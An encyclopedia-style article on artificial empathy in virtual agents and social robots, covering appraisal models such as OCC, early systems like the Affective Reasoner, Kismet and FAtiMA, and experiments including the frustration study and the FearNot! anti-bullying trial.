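# Artificial empathy in social robots and virtual agents

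## What researchers meant by artificial empathy

Artificial empathy, or computational empathy, is any mechanism that lets a machine detect another's emotional state or situation and respond appropriately. Researchers have built such mechanisms since around 1990, mostly into virtual agents (animated on-screen characters that talk or play with a user) and social robots, which do the same with a physical body. The applications include tutoring, health counselling and companionship. Before large language models, designers drew on psychological theory and either wrote the emotional rules by hand or trained small models for a single setting.

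In 2005 Scott Brave, Clifford Nass and Kevin Hutchinson had people play casino-style blackjack on a computer alongside a character shown as a picture of a human face, with both playing against the same dealer. In one version, the character's expression and accompanying text were negative when the person lost a hand and positive when the person won. In the other, the character reacted to its own wins and losses. The program based these reactions on the result of the hand, using a very simple emotion model. Paiva, Leite and colleagues (2017) report in their survey *Empathy in Virtual Agents and Robots* that people found the character more likable, trustworthy and caring when it reacted to their wins and losses than when it reacted to its own.

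### Affective and cognitive empathy

Psychologists have never settled on one definition of empathy, but most accounts have two parts. Cognitive empathy means working out what another feels and why, without having to share the feeling. For example, a doctor can understand why a patient is frightened without being afraid. Affective empathy means coming to share, or be moved by, what another feels. Newborn babies who cry when they hear other babies cry share a distress in this way, even though they cannot understand it.

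Cognitive and affective empathy often overlap. In *Concepts and Evaluation of Psychological Models of Empathy* (2009), Enz, Zoll and colleagues pointed out that affective empathy can arise directly from another person's expression or from understanding their situation. Only the direct route reliably produces nearly the same emotion in the observer. Someone who has thought about the situation may instead feel pity, which the other person does not feel.

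Whether a machine can have the affective part of empathy is a hard question. In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, Lim and Yalçin (2026) imagine a robot that says "I'm sorry you had a bad day" and a person who replies "Do you really feel sorry?" They observe that both older hand-built systems and today's language models address how a machine expresses empathy, but not whether it feels anything. Some neuroscientists would not count expression alone as empathy. Frederique de Vignemont and Tania Singer hold that empathy exists only if the observer is in an affective state. Engineers have mostly used functional definitions, which describe what a system takes in and what it does in response.

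### Mechanism, modulation and response

Paiva and colleagues adopt the psychologist Martin Hoffman's definition, under which empathy gives a person "feelings that are more congruent with another's situation than with his own situation". An empathic emotion therefore has to fit the other's situation but need not match the other's emotion, so anger on behalf of a frightened child would count. Starting from this definition, they require an empathic agent to simulate three processes.

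The empathy mechanism produces the empathic emotion. In people, this happens partly through mimicry, in which copying another person's face or posture affects what they feel themselves. It also happens through role-taking, which means imagining how they would feel in the other's place or, with more effort, how the other feels there. A machine needs some way to read faces, voices or bodily signals for mimicry, and a representation of what is happening to the person for role-taking. Paiva and colleagues want agents to use the situation as well as the signals, because people hide emotions. If a child keeps a straight face after losing a queen at chess, a face classifier can't detect the reaction, but an agent can still use the loss on the board.

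Modulation strengthens or weakens the emotion. De Vignemont and Singer argue that people must modulate their empathy, since anyone who automatically caught every emotion they saw would live in permanent turmoil. The factors fall into four groups: the emotion itself (sadness is easier to empathise with than jealousy), the relationship (people respond more to friends and to those who resemble them), the situation (whether the other person deserves what happened, or is present at all) and the observer's own mood and personality. Most of these factors are human biases, so a designer who copies them into a machine copies the biases too. Few designers had built in modulation by 2017. Of the fourteen systems for virtual agents and robots that Paiva and colleagues classify, only five modulate the empathic emotion in any way, and the blackjack character is not among them.

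The empathic response is outward behavior, such as a facial expression, a tone of voice, a sentence, or an action that changes the other's state. In humans, another person's distress can move an observer to help, but it can also upset the observer so much that they withdraw.

### Agents that express empathy and agents that elicit it

Under Paiva's definition, an agent is empathic if it responds emotionally in a way that fits the user's situation, or another agent's, better than its own. It is also empathic if its design and behaviour lead *users* to respond in a way that fits the agent's situation.

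The caring version of the blackjack character is an empathy-expressing agent because it responds to the person's feelings. In the teaching program FearNot!, a child watches a cartoon pupil being bullied and then advises the victim. The pupil is an empathy-eliciting agent, since the child does the empathising and the character needs no empathic ability.

A robot that displays empathy can lead people to feel more empathy for it. The robotic head EDDIE played a guessing game with people, and in one condition it expressed emotions and mirrored the player's facial expressions. Players in that condition felt more empathy for the robot than players who met a neutral version.

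### Appraisal and the OCC model

The blackjack program had to get from "the player lost the hand" to "negative expression". Psychologists call the step between an event and an emotion appraisal. A person evaluates the event against their goals and standards, and the result determines the emotion. When a football team scores, its fans are delighted and the opposing fans are dismayed because the two groups want opposite outcomes.

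Programmers most often took their account of appraisal from a theory that Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published in 1988, known as the OCC model after their initials. It sorts emotions by whether a person is judging how desirable an event is, how praiseworthy an agent's action is or how appealing an object is. *Overview of the Theory*, in the second edition of their book (Ortony, Clore and Collins, 2022), further divides the event-based emotions into those about one's own well-being (joy and distress), about prospects (such as hope and fear) and about the fortunes of others.

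The fortunes-of-others group is where empathy comes in. It contains four basic emotions, for which Elliott (2021), in *Emotion Categories*, gives one-line definitions that fit into a small table:

| | The event is desirable for the other | The event is undesirable for the other |
|---|---|---|
| **The observer is pleased** | happy-for | gloating |
| **The observer is displeased** | resentment | sorry-for |

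Suppose a virtual character called Tom has a classmate, Lena, who fails an exam. The program first appraises the event from Lena's side. She wanted to pass, so the failure is undesirable for her, say −0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. A simple rule could then multiply this by how much Tom likes Lena. If his liking is 0.5, the product is −0.4, which means Tom is displeased about something bad for Lena, and the program gives him a sorry-for emotion of strength 0.4. If his liking is −0.5, the product is +0.4 and Tom gloats. The OCC model also includes whether Lena deserved to fail (perhaps she didn't study) and what her failure means for Tom (perhaps they were competing for the same scholarship). Either could strengthen or weaken the result.

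The numbers and the multiplication are only an illustration. Psychological theories rarely include parameters, and Paiva and colleagues warn that programmers who choose their own can end up with a model far from the original theory.

Tom's response depends on the goals the program assigns to Lena. If these are wrong and she wanted to leave the school anyway, Tom will feel sorry for someone who is relieved. The example also shows that understanding another's misfortune does not imply goodwill, because Tom needs the same information to gloat as to feel sorry. Enz and colleagues count gloating as a possible outcome of an empathic process, but it should not qualify as empathy under Hoffman's definition, because pleasure does not fit Lena's situation.

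Moral emotions mostly fall outside this group. Reisenzein (2015) separates reactions to other people's good or bad fortune from emotions about whether people keep or break norms, such as guilt and indignation. A program that computes pity does not also represent wrongdoing unless someone adds that to it.

### Output selection and motivation

Paiva and colleagues use the term "empathic response" for both showing an emotion and acting on it, which are very different things to build. In output selection, another's emotion only determines which word, face or gesture the machine produces, whereas in motivation, another's welfare affects the values the machine uses to rank all its actions.

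For example, a household robot that can vacuum the hall now or wait might detect through its microphone that the noise upsets someone. With output selection, the robot apologises in a soft voice and then vacuums the hall, because the person's distress hasn't changed the value of vacuuming. With motivation, the distress lowers that value, and the robot may wait instead.

In symbols, a machine of the output-selecting sort picks the action *a* with the highest task value T(*a*), and looks up a suitable display separately. A motivated machine picks the action with the highest

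V(*a*) = T(*a*) + *w* × W(*a*),

where W(*a*) is the expected effect of the action on the other's welfare and *w* is the weight that this welfare carries. (A weighted sum is the simplest way to do it, though not the only one.) Let the task value be 5 for vacuuming now and 3 for waiting, and let the effect on the person be −4 and 0. With *w* = 1 vacuuming scores 1 and waiting scores 3, so the robot waits. With *w* = 0 it vacuums, whatever its face is doing. A negative *w* would make it seek out the noise, which is gloating turned into a policy, so for kindness the weight has to be positive as well as present.

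The test for any system is then whether the other party's state only determines what the agent displays or changes how the agent ranks all its actions. Researchers can answer this from the system's design without settling whether the machine feels anything.

As Paiva and colleagues describe it, the blackjack character is a case of output selection, since its emotions were expressed through a face and text. Most of the systems in their survey look similar. MAX, a virtual human from Bielefeld University, is harder to classify. In one scenario he builds a tower with a person, and his degree of empathy affects how he helps, which is more than a display. Still, this is one kind of help in one task, and nothing in the description suggests that the person's state would affect any other choice MAX could make. Paiva and colleagues note how little work there had been on actions that reduce a person's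 distress.

Output selection can still help people. The Empathic Companion, a character that chose its comments based on users' bodily signals during a simulated job interview, significantly lowered their arousal and stress when they received an interview question, compared with a version that gave no such support. This result is evidence about the effect of the words, but it does not show what the machine would do when comforting someone conflicts with its task.

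### Perceived empathy

Most evaluations measure perceived empathy, usually with a questionnaire that asks users how empathic they judge a machine to be. They don't measure the mechanism or the motivation.

Psychologists already had good questionnaires for measuring empathy in people. The standard one, which Mark Davis published in 1983, has four subscales, including perspective-taking and empathic concern. People rate how well statements about their own feelings and habits describe them. A robot has no such self-knowledge to report, and a programmer could make it give any answer, so researchers adapted the questionnaire so that users rated the robot.

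A European project called EMOTE wrote fourteen statements, modelled on Davis's, for rating robots in two learning scenarios. Users rated, for example, whether the robot sometimes "did not feel sorry for me when I was having problems". Someone who has only done a lesson with a robot must also rate whether it would pity a person who suffered unfair treatment, which that user has had no chance to see. Other statements assume the robot has an inner life, such as the statement that it is often touched by what happens around it. When the survey appeared in 2017, nobody had validated the EMOTE questionnaire, and most researchers were instead measuring qualities such as likeability, friendship or social presence (the sense of being with someone), whose relation to empathy was unknown.

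Researchers later developed scales to measure the empathy people perceive in robots and other technology. *Artificial Empathy Classification* (2023) describes the Robot's Perceived Empathy scale of 2019, which has 18 items covering empathic understanding and empathic response. Its developers drew on a human questionnaire and dropped the items that did not apply to robots. In *A Robot That Listens* (2025), participants filled in the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale after a conversation with a robot and rated their closeness to it on separate scales.

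The difficulty mostly disappears for empathy-eliciting agents, because the human is the one who empathises and can report on it. *Changing human's impression of empathy from agent by verbalizing agent's position* (2024) uses statements grouped under headings similar to Davis's. They describe the respondent's own reactions to a robot, such as wanting to protect it when others take advantage of it.

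Even a sound scale of perceived empathy reveals little about what produced the impression. Many studies use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person controls a machine that participants take to be autonomous, and such a machine can earn high ratings without an empathic program. Enz and colleagues met a similar problem when they compared three models of empathy: one derived from OCC, one from a general theory of the mind, and one made of plain if-then rules. Two psychologists rewrote a newspaper columnist's answers to four readers' moral dilemmas to fit each model, and 26 people rated how empathic the answers were. The ratings depended strongly on the dilemma, and the model had no significant overall effect. Whichever model was used, raters found an answer about a radio antenna on a family's roof more empathic than one about a stranger who sat too close in a cinema. The study was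 small, the rewritten answers differed by only a few phrases, and no rater saw every version of a dilemma, so it cannot show that the models are equivalent. If anything, the if-then rules scored highest, which the researchers attributed to their answers being easier to read.

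## First machines that responded to emotion, 1988 to 2005

The OCC model of 1988 gave explicit conditions for each emotion, so a programmer could try to implement them in code. A few programs had already dealt with emotion. Kenneth Colby's PARRY imitated a paranoid patient, and ACRES, which Nico Frijda and Jaap Swagerman wrote in the Netherlands, used emotion to decide which of its own concerns was most pressing. But ACRES kept no record of what anyone else wanted, so it could not represent, for example, a man pitying a friend whose mother's garage has burned down.

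### The Affective Reasoner

Clark Elliott's doctoral thesis, *The Affective Reasoner* (1992), describes a program that simulated taxi drivers in a schematic Chicago, where they picked up passengers, sat in traffic and got speeding tickets. Each driver had a database of goals, standards and preferences, and the program compared every event with it. If something matched, the program filled in a form with nine fields, and the pattern of filled fields determined which of 24 types of emotion the driver had. Otherwise, the driver had no reaction.

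Elliott's example is a speeding ticket. Tom gets one, and his friend Harry sees it happen. Five of the nine fields matter here, and a driver who dislikes Tom makes a useful third case:

| Whose emotion | About whom | Event for self | Event for the other | Reaction | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | – | undesirable | – | – | distress |
| Harry, Tom's friend | Tom | – | undesirable | displeased | pity |
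| a driver who dislikes Tom | Tom | – | undesirable | pleased | gloating |

The program looks up what Harry believes Tom wants, in a separate database that Harry keeps about Tom, and then whether the two are friends or enemies. Harry needs no goal of his own about speeding tickets. The other four fields cover expectations, blame, responsibility and the appeal of objects. If Tom thinks that police should not stop drivers who are going as fast as everyone else, the program also fills in the fields for blame and responsibility, and Tom is angry. The theory didn't settle whether an angry driver is also still distressed, so Elliott made what he calls an arbitrary decision that anger replaces distress.

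The drivers could also learn about each other. In one episode, Tom picks up a seedy-looking passenger bound for Joliet, flushes, stutters and claims to be short of fuel. Harry doesn't know that such passengers frighten Tom, but he has a stored case in which flushing and stuttering accompanied fear. The program searches for a goal that would explain the fear, infers that Tom may want to keep his money, and adds this to Harry's model of Tom.

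Later a similar passenger turns up when a driver called Dick is first in the queue. Harry, who likes long trips because they pay well, assumes that Dick is like Tom and offers to take the passenger instead. The program works out that Dick would have no reaction if Harry took the fare, but would be happy about the money if he took it himself. Dick refuses, and Harry corrects his assumption about him.

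Harry showed cognitive empathy when he worked out what another driver feared, and he did it to get a fare. Dick's refusal comes closer to motivation, because he chose between two actions by the emotions he expected from each. Harry's gain did not affect that choice because it produced no emotion in Dick. If the program had listed them as friends, Dick might have been pleased for Harry and so taken Harry's welfare into account. Elliott does not develop the example this way, and he calls the negotiation rudimentary.

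By 1998, Elliott and his colleagues had analysed about 600 emotional scenarios and had needed to add only love, hate, jealousy and envy to the OCC emotion types (Elliott, 1998). But the drivers lived in a simulated world where the program labelled every event with its type. A program responding to a person at a keyboard would not have those labels.

### Picard's programme

Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the MIT Media Laboratory, wanted computers to deal with their users' emotions, but she first had to argue that the subject was respectable. Her 1995 technical report *Affective Computing* begins with the stigma that emotions carry in science, where people regard them as the opposite of logical argument and repeatable experiment. Her 1997 book of the same name set out a research programme covering any computing that relates to, arises from or deliberately influences emotion.

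Picard wanted computers to recognise people's emotions and to express emotion in ways people could read. More controversially, she thought some machines might need something that works like emotion internally. She drew on the work of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients with emotions blunted by brain damage could still reason but made disastrous decisions in their own lives. If people need emotion to choose well, she argued, perhaps flexible machines do too. She still thought some machines were fine as rigid tools.

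These aims can be pursued separately. A computer can recognise frustration without having any emotion-like process of its own. The best-known robot of the period had such a process but did not attend to the user's feelings.

### Kismet

Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robotic head with movable eyes, eyebrows, eyelids, ears and lips, at MIT in the late 1990s. She modelled its interactions with people on those between an infant and a caregiver. Kismet had no language and responded through posture, facial expression and the tone of its babbling. Lim and Yalçin call it the canonical emotion-aware system in robotics.

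Kismet's program kept three internal quantities that Breazeal called drives. The social drive was for contact with people, the stimulation drive for playthings such as toys, and the fatigue drive for rest. Each had a middle range that counted as satisfied. When nobody was around, the social drive drifted to the understimulated end of its scale, and when somebody came too close or moved too vigorously, it went to the overwhelmed end. The drives influenced which of the competing behaviours controlled the robot. An understimulated Kismet looked for a person, a satisfied one kept engaging with the person in front of it, and an overwhelmed one turned away.

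The emotion system combined the state of the robot's drives with what it perceived and whether its current behaviour was succeeding. It scored all of these on three scales: arousal, valence (how favourable the situation was) and stance (how approachable the thing in front of it was). Processes for separate emotions, including fear, anger, joy and sorrow, then competed based on these scores. The winning process could trigger a behaviour. Fear, for example, could make the robot pull back from a threatening object.

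The three scores also controlled Kismet's face. Breazeal gave each basic expression its own position on the three scales. The program blended the expressions nearest to the robot's current scores, so Kismet could look anywhere from mildly to extremely unhappy.

If a visitor shakes a toy right in front of Kismet's eyes, the stimulation drive moves towards the overwhelmed end, arousal rises, valence falls, and the face shows distress. Most people then back off, and the drive returns to its middle range. Kismet's expression regulates the visitor's behaviour, much as a baby's crying regulates a parent's.

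Kismet's drives affected what it did, so it had motivation in a way that a program choosing only a face or a sentence doesn't. But the drives tracked the robot's own stimulation, so a weeping visitor at a comfortable distance would have satisfied the social drive as well as a cheerful one. The emotion system could tell praise from scolding by a person's tone of voice, but it treated them as good or bad for the robot, and scolding made Kismet look sad. People cared about Kismet, but nothing in its design represented how they were doing, so it is better described as an empathy-eliciting agent than an empathic one.

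### The claim that people treat computers socially

The visitors' readiness to look after a metal head fits the claim in *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) that people treat computers, television and new media like real people and places. The book opens with preschool children who are asked what would happen to a bag of popcorn on a television screen if someone turned the set upside down. Many of them think the popcorn would spill. Reeves and Nass argued that adults similarly apply social rules, without noticing, to machines they know are machines.

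They took findings about how people treat each other and reran the experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. Nass and colleagues (1996) predicted from theories of human groups that people would see a computer as a teammate if they shared an identity with it or if their result depended on it. Other experiments of this kind found that people liked a computer more when it flattered them. Rehm (2008) notes in *She is just stupid* that how much technical expertise people attribute to a system depends on whether its synthesised voice is male or female.

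If the claim is right, a designer should be able to make a computer that comforts people by copying what a skilled human comforter says, without giving the computer feelings.

### The frustration experiment

Jonathan Klein, Youngme Moon and Picard tried this. They reported the experiment briefly in *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (1999) and published a full article in 2002. Seventy people came to test what they thought was a new web-based game, with a chance of winning $100. Everyone played for five minutes. For half of them, the character kept freezing while the clock ran, as if the network were slow, and these players afterwards rated themselves as more frustrated than the others.

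The computer then presented one of three questionnaires, which all used friendly language and took about the same time. One had closed questions that left no room to mention feelings or delays. Another let people describe the problem and how they felt. The third had mostly the same questions as the second, but the computer also replied to the answers. For example, it told very frustrated players that they seemed to have felt really frustrated and asked whether that was about right. It then expressed empathy to match the reported level ("That must feel lousy") and apologized for "its part in giving you a crummy experience". The program chose its text using people's own ratings of their frustration and did not detect frustration itself, so it was a nearly pure example of output selection.

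Everyone then played a version of the game without delays. The researchers had made the game boring on purpose, and they measured how long each person chose to play, from a required three minutes up to a limit of twenty. Those who had received the empathic replies played significantly longer than those whose feelings the computer had ignored (t(45) = 2.63, p < .01) and those who had only vented (t(44) = 3.97, p < .01). Letting people vent made no significant difference compared with ignoring them.

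The replies changed what people did, and this is harder to attribute to extra attention because the questionnaires were equally long and friendly. Whether the replies relieved frustration is less certain. Picard (2005) described the result as a behavioural effect of reduced frustration, but the experiment measured how long people played. Players who had experienced the delays also played longer overall than those who had not, which is odd if long play is a sign of low frustration. Klein and colleagues explain this as a rebound, in which the second game pleasantly surprised players who had struggled through the first, and they compare playing times only within each group.

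The replies also lengthened play among people who had experienced no delays, and the interaction between delays and type of questionnaire was not significant. If the replies worked by relieving frustration, they should have helped the frustrated players most, but with eleven or twelve people in each of the six groups, the experiment could easily have missed such a difference. People may also simply like a computer that answers them. The replies combined active listening, empathy, sympathy and an apology, so the experiment couldn't show which of these made people play longer.

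In the longer article, Klein, Moon and Picard discuss possible misuse. Their measure was continued use, so a company could, for example, use an easy apology to keep people using a slow and irritating product.

### The blackjack experiment

Unlike the text-only frustration program, the character in *Computers that care* (Brave, Nass and Hutchinson, 2005) had a face. The study tested whether it matters whose fortunes the character reacts to. Ninety-six people played blackjack alongside a character that reacted emotionally to the player's hands, to its own, to both, or showed no emotion. Crossing these four versions with gender gave eight groups, with twelve people in each if the groups were equal.

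When the character showed emotion about the player's hands, people rated it more highly and felt more supported, but emotion about its own hands had no such effect. The researchers varied the two kinds of emotion separately, so they could rule out that people just prefer a lively face to a blank one.

People who played cards against MAX, the Bielefeld virtual human, found it strange when he cheered for their victories, Lim and Yalçin report. The players' reaction may have depended on the game, since a character that plays only against the dealer loses nothing when the player wins.

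### Short studies and the strength of the claim

Both experiments support a modest version of Reeves and Nass's claim, that social behaviour from a machine changes how people rate it and how long they stay with it, even when they know it is a machine. They can't support the stronger version, that people treat machines like people, because each compared one machine with another and neither included a human partner.

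In Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation*, participants had a structured text conversation with a computer program, which some of them believed was a person. Those participants put more effort into the relationship, although the program was the same. Rehm describes user studies of virtual characters as inconclusive and sometimes contradictory. People seem to apply some of their social habits to computers but not others, and designers who want to know which ones have to test each case.

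The other limit was time, since Klein's own thesis, *Computer Response to User Frustration*, claims only that people may benefit emotionally "in the short term" from such programs. A sentence like "That must feel lousy" might well lose its effect by the tenth time, especially if the software still freezes, and a single-session experiment can't detect that. Picard wrote that the next need was to handle social and emotional interaction over the long term. She proposed meeting it with relational agents, computer characters that maintain a working relationship with a user over many sessions, such as the exercise adviser Laura.

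## FearNot! and characters designed to be pitied, 2000 to 2010

The frustration program and the caring blackjack character responded to a user's feelings. From about 2000, other researchers instead built characters who were in trouble, hoping that users would feel for them and learn by helping them.

### Carmen's Bright IDEAS

Marsella, Johnson and LaBore (2000) presented Carmen's Bright IDEAS, an animated drama for mothers of children with cancer. Carmen has a nine-year-old son with newly diagnosed leukaemia and a five-year-old daughter, Diana, who throws tantrums. In the central act, Carmen talks to a counsellor, Gina, who teaches her a method for tackling problems: identify one that has a solution, develop options, evaluate them, act, and see if it worked. The mother using the program picks Carmen's thoughts, rather than her spoken lines, from balloons on the screen (one reads "I hope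 this helps with Diana"), and the choice changes Carmen's simulated emotions.

In *Expressive Behaviors for Virtual Worlds*, Marsella, Gratch and Rickel describe what can happen when Gina asks why Diana has tantrums. The program represents Carmen as someone who wants to be a good mother and holds herself responsible for her children's behaviour, so the question makes her anxious. If the user picks a thought that adds to the anxiety, Carmen may cope by saying that Diana is just being babyish. The program then appraises Carmen's own words, which raises her guilt at having belittled her daughter, and she may go on to blame herself. Gina reassures Carmen when she is distraught and presses her to take the next step when she is calmer.

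The developers tried the software in an exploratory arm of a clinical trial. According to ISI, the Californian institute where they worked, mothers found the story believable and felt that it helped them remember the method and apply it to their own problems. These opinions don't show that the software made anyone less distressed. *Specificity of Problem-Solving Skills Training in Mothers of Children* (Sahler, Dolgin and colleagues, 2013) mentions evidence that the method reduces mothers' anxiety and depression, as background to a further trial, but that evidence concerns the training, not the software.

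### One episode of FearNot!

FearNot! applied the same idea to school bullying, for children aged about 8 to 12. A European group that included Ana Paiva in Lisbon and Ruth Aylett in Edinburgh developed it. The child plays an invisible friend to the bullied cartoon pupil.

*Feeling and Reasoning* (Dias and Paiva, 2005) describes the first episode. John is studying in a classroom when Luke comes in and insults him. John has a goal of fighting back when insulted, but every plan he can make carries a risk that Luke will hit him, so he gives up and does nothing. Luke notices John's book on the table, pushes it to the floor and tells him to come and get it. When John picks it up, Luke pushes him over. John cries, and Luke calls him a wimp, then threatens him to make him stop crying and keep quiet about it.

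The bullying scene ends there, and John appears alone on the screen to ask the child for advice. The child types an answer in ordinary words. The program uses key words to sort it into one of three suggestions: fight back, ignore the bully or tell someone. Any answer containing "hit", "kick" or "punch" counts as advice to fight back. John then checks his memory of what he has already tried. He has never fought back, so he accepts that suggestion and confronts Luke in the next episode.

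John doesn't always follow advice. In the version that schools later tested, the victim could turn down a strategy because he did not feel strong enough to stand up to the bully. If he did try it, the result depended on chance. The researchers rated each strategy from 0 (never works) to 10 (always works), based on earlier studies of how children respond to bullying and on whether the bullying was physical or social. A strategy rated 3 should work in about three attempts out of ten, so a child can give reasonable advice and still watch it fail.

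This makes the simulation more realistic than a story in which the right answer always works, but what children learn about which strategies work is only as reliable as the numbers, which come from averages over many children in other schools. A particular child's bully may respond quite differently.

### FAtiMA, the program behind the characters

The simplest way to make such a drama is to script it, as the developers had done in an earlier version. But the characters in that version behaved the same way whatever the child recommended, which undermined the exercise, since a child who tells John to fight back expects to see him do it. Scripting every combination of advice and outcome would take far too much animation, so Dias and Paiva gave each character its own goals and emotions and let the story develop from the characters' interactions. Their architecture became known as FAtiMA, short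 for FearNot! Affective Mind Architecture.

FAtiMA has a fast layer and a slow one. The fast layer compares each event with a list of rules written by the character's author, and the matching rule immediately produces an emotion. Most OCC emotions come from this layer, including distress, anger and gloating. Some of them trigger an impulsive act, which Dias and Paiva call an action tendency. John cries when he is very sad, while Luke shows sadness in a completely different way. The slow layer makes plans and has to update all of them after each event. This takes time, so immediate reactions, such as a boy crying when he falls over, come from the fast layer.

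A matching rule only gives an emotion's potential strength. The program subtracts the character's threshold for that emotion, and the character feels what is left. If an insult has an anger potential of 6, a character with a threshold of 5 feels anger of strength 1, and one with a threshold of 2 feels anger of strength 4. The emotion then fades according to

I(*t*) = I₀ × e^(−*bt*),

where I₀ is the starting strength, *t* is the time since then and *b* sets how fast this emotion fades in this character. An author can make a peaceful character by giving it a high threshold and a large *b* for anger. Two characters with identical goals can therefore react differently to the same event. (The program also keeps track of mood and excitement, which strengthen or weaken later emotions.)

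Planning produces hope and fear in a character. The character has some goals that it pursues, such as fighting back, and others that it only tries to maintain, such as not getting hurt. When the planner finds a plan for a goal of the first kind, it computes hope from the goal's importance and the chance that the plan will work. If the plan endangers a goal of the second kind, it also computes fear from that goal's importance and the likelihood of harm. The program then compares the strengths of the two emotions.

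Suppose, for illustration, that the program multiplies importance by probability. John's goal of fighting back has importance 4 and his plan has a 50% chance of working, which gives a hope of 2. Not getting hurt has importance 8, and he puts the chance that Luke will hit him at 60%, which gives a fear of 4.8. Fear is stronger, so John drops the plan. When the child types "punch him", the program raises the importance of fighting back but doesn't change his fear. If the importance goes up to 10, hope becomes 5 and John confronts Luke. If it only goes up to 8, hope becomes 4 and he still backs out.

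The comparison is part of what psychologists call coping. People cope with a bad situation by changing it or by changing how they think about it, and FAtiMA simulates both. When John drops a plan, the program lowers the importance of the goal, so he is a little less distressed at having failed. When his hope is stronger than his fear but some fear remains, he can accept that he may get hurt, or lower his estimate of the chance that Luke will hit back, which Dias and Paiva call wishful thinking. The division into two kinds of coping came from Carmen's Bright IDEAS, whose purpose was to teach mothers to choose between them.

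All of this emotion belongs to John and concerns what happens to John. It affects what he does, which is more than a change of facial expression, but the child's welfare isn't among his goals. The program receives nothing from the child except typed advice, and it makes John feel satisfied whenever he gets a suggestion, whether the child is upset, bored or joking. Any empathy has to come from the child. (Researchers later added a model of empathy to FAtiMA, so that characters could respond to each other's emotions.)

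### Whether children felt for John

Dias and Paiva tried the new version on eleven children aged eight to eleven at a Portuguese school. Most liked John best and Luke least, and felt sorry for John and angry with Luke. The children also rated the conversations with John on scales from 1 (best) to 5. The table compares their average ratings with those from the earlier, scripted version.

| Question | Scripted version | FAtiMA version |
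|---|---|---|
| Did the conversations seem real? | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Were the conversations interesting? | 2.0 | 1.64 |
| Did the victim follow the advice? | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Did you help the victim? | 1.8 | 1.27 |

The differences all favour the FAtiMA version, but eleven children is a tiny sample, and the two versions differed in more than their architecture. Children chose a strategy by pressing a button in the scripted version but typed to John in their own words in the new one, and they may have enjoyed typing more. Dias and Paiva call their results "very limited". Children had also felt empathy for the scripted characters, which suggests that their pity for John didn't depend on his having simulated emotions. If the simulation added anything, it was the sense that he had listened.

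Both FearNot! and Carmen's Bright IDEAS were designed to use people's bias towards others like themselves, so their characters resembled their users. Carmen's worries about her sick son, her daughter and her job were like those of the mothers who used the software, and Marsella and colleagues hoped that a mother would identify with her. FearNot! had separate stories for boys and girls, with more physical bullying in the boys' stories and more exclusion and rumour in the girls'.

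They also had a reason from learning theory, which holds that people learn coping skills best when emotionally involved in a situation very like the one they will face. But a character made to resemble one group suits everyone else less well, so each new audience needs new stories, and both projects were short of the time and money to produce them. Some mothers asked for scenes about marital problems, which Carmen's drama didn't include.

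### The controlled trial

The project's main test was a trial in the 2007–2008 school year. It involved 1,129 children with an average age of 8.9 in 27 primary schools, 18 in the UK and 9 in Germany. Sapouna, Wolke and colleagues reported the trial in *Virtual learning intervention to reduce bullying victimization in primary school* (2010).

The researchers had planned to assign classes at random, but found that many of the schools' computers couldn't run the software. They instead gave FearNot! to classes with up-to-date computers and put the others in a control group that would receive it later. Every class had a short session on what bullying is. Children in the FearNot! classes then used the program individually for 30 minutes a week over three weeks, while the control classes had their normal lessons. Teachers were not to help with coping strategies unless a child was struggling to find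 any advice.

Of the 555 children in classes allocated to FearNot!, 460 received the program. A figure of 1,129 users therefore includes the control group.

The main measure was a questionnaire about bullying in the past month. Children counted as victims if they reported more than four incidents of either direct bullying (such as hitting, threats or name-calling) or relational bullying (such as exclusion or nasty rumours). About a quarter of each group were victims at the start. The researchers repeated the questionnaire one week and four weeks after the last session and counted how many of the original victims had escaped, meaning they were no longer victims of either kind.

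| Original victims who had escaped | FearNot! classes | Control classes |
|---|---|---|
| **One week after** | 50% (53 of 106) | 35.5% (44 of 124) |
| UK | 52.5% | 27.3% |
| Germany | 46.8% | 48.9% |
| **Four weeks after** | 53.8% (56 of 104) | 50.4% (62 of 123) |
| UK | 49.1% | 43.4% |
| Germany | 59.6% | 61.7% |

At one week, victims who had used FearNot! were about 1.4 times as likely to have escaped bullying as victims in the control group (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.81). By four weeks the difference had nearly vanished because the control group had caught up, not because the FearNot! group had relapsed. About half of the control group's victims had escaped without the program. Being a victim at this age is often temporary, at least as the questionnaire measured it, so at most FearNot! sped up an escape that many children would have made anyway.

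Children answered questions about the past month, which at the first follow-up included all three weeks of sessions with the program. The effect appeared in those answers but not in answers about the following four weeks.

FearNot! helped only in the UK, where it nearly doubled the escape rate at one week. German children did equally well with and without it. The UK result is largely due to the low escape rate in the UK control group, 27.3%, which was far below that of the German controls. British children in FearNot! classes escaped at about the same rate as German children who had never seen the program.

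Sapouna and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference between the British and German results. The British children were a year older on average, probably read and wrote better, and were more used to computers. German teachers followed the instructions more closely but liked the software less. Four of the ten German teachers rated it poor or very poor, compared with one of thirteen in the UK. Seven of the ten said they would definitely or probably not use it again, compared with two of thirteen in the UK. In both countries the software was unstable, and children used it for an average of 52 of the planned 90 minutes.

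The trial also looked at all the children, including those who had not been victims. One week after the program, 20.8% of the FearNot! group were victims, compared with 27.4% of the control group. After adjustment for earlier bullying, age and gender, this difference was statistically significant in the UK but not for the two countries together. At four weeks the rates were 20.5% and 21.4%. The program lets children advise a victim to punch someone, but rates of bullying others did not rise.

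### What the trial could not separate

Up-to-date computers are unlikely to be spread evenly across schools, and better-equipped schools might also handle bullying better. In an appendix, Sapouna and colleagues report that 70% of the FearNot! classes were relatively well off, compared with 50% of the control classes. The difference was not statistically significant, but a gap of that size could hardly have been with only about twenty classes in each group. The children and teachers also knew who was using the program, and the children reported the outcome themselves.

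A larger difficulty is that the trial had no group that did the same exercises without the empathic characters. Such a group could have read about a bullying incident, typed advice and learned how it turned out, without seeing an animated John cry. The one-week effect might therefore have come from pity for the victim, from practice at thinking up responses, or from spending three weeks on bullying while other classes had different lessons. Sapouna and colleagues point to pilot studies in which children felt strongly for the victim, but the trial did not test whether the children who felt most were more likely to escape bullying.

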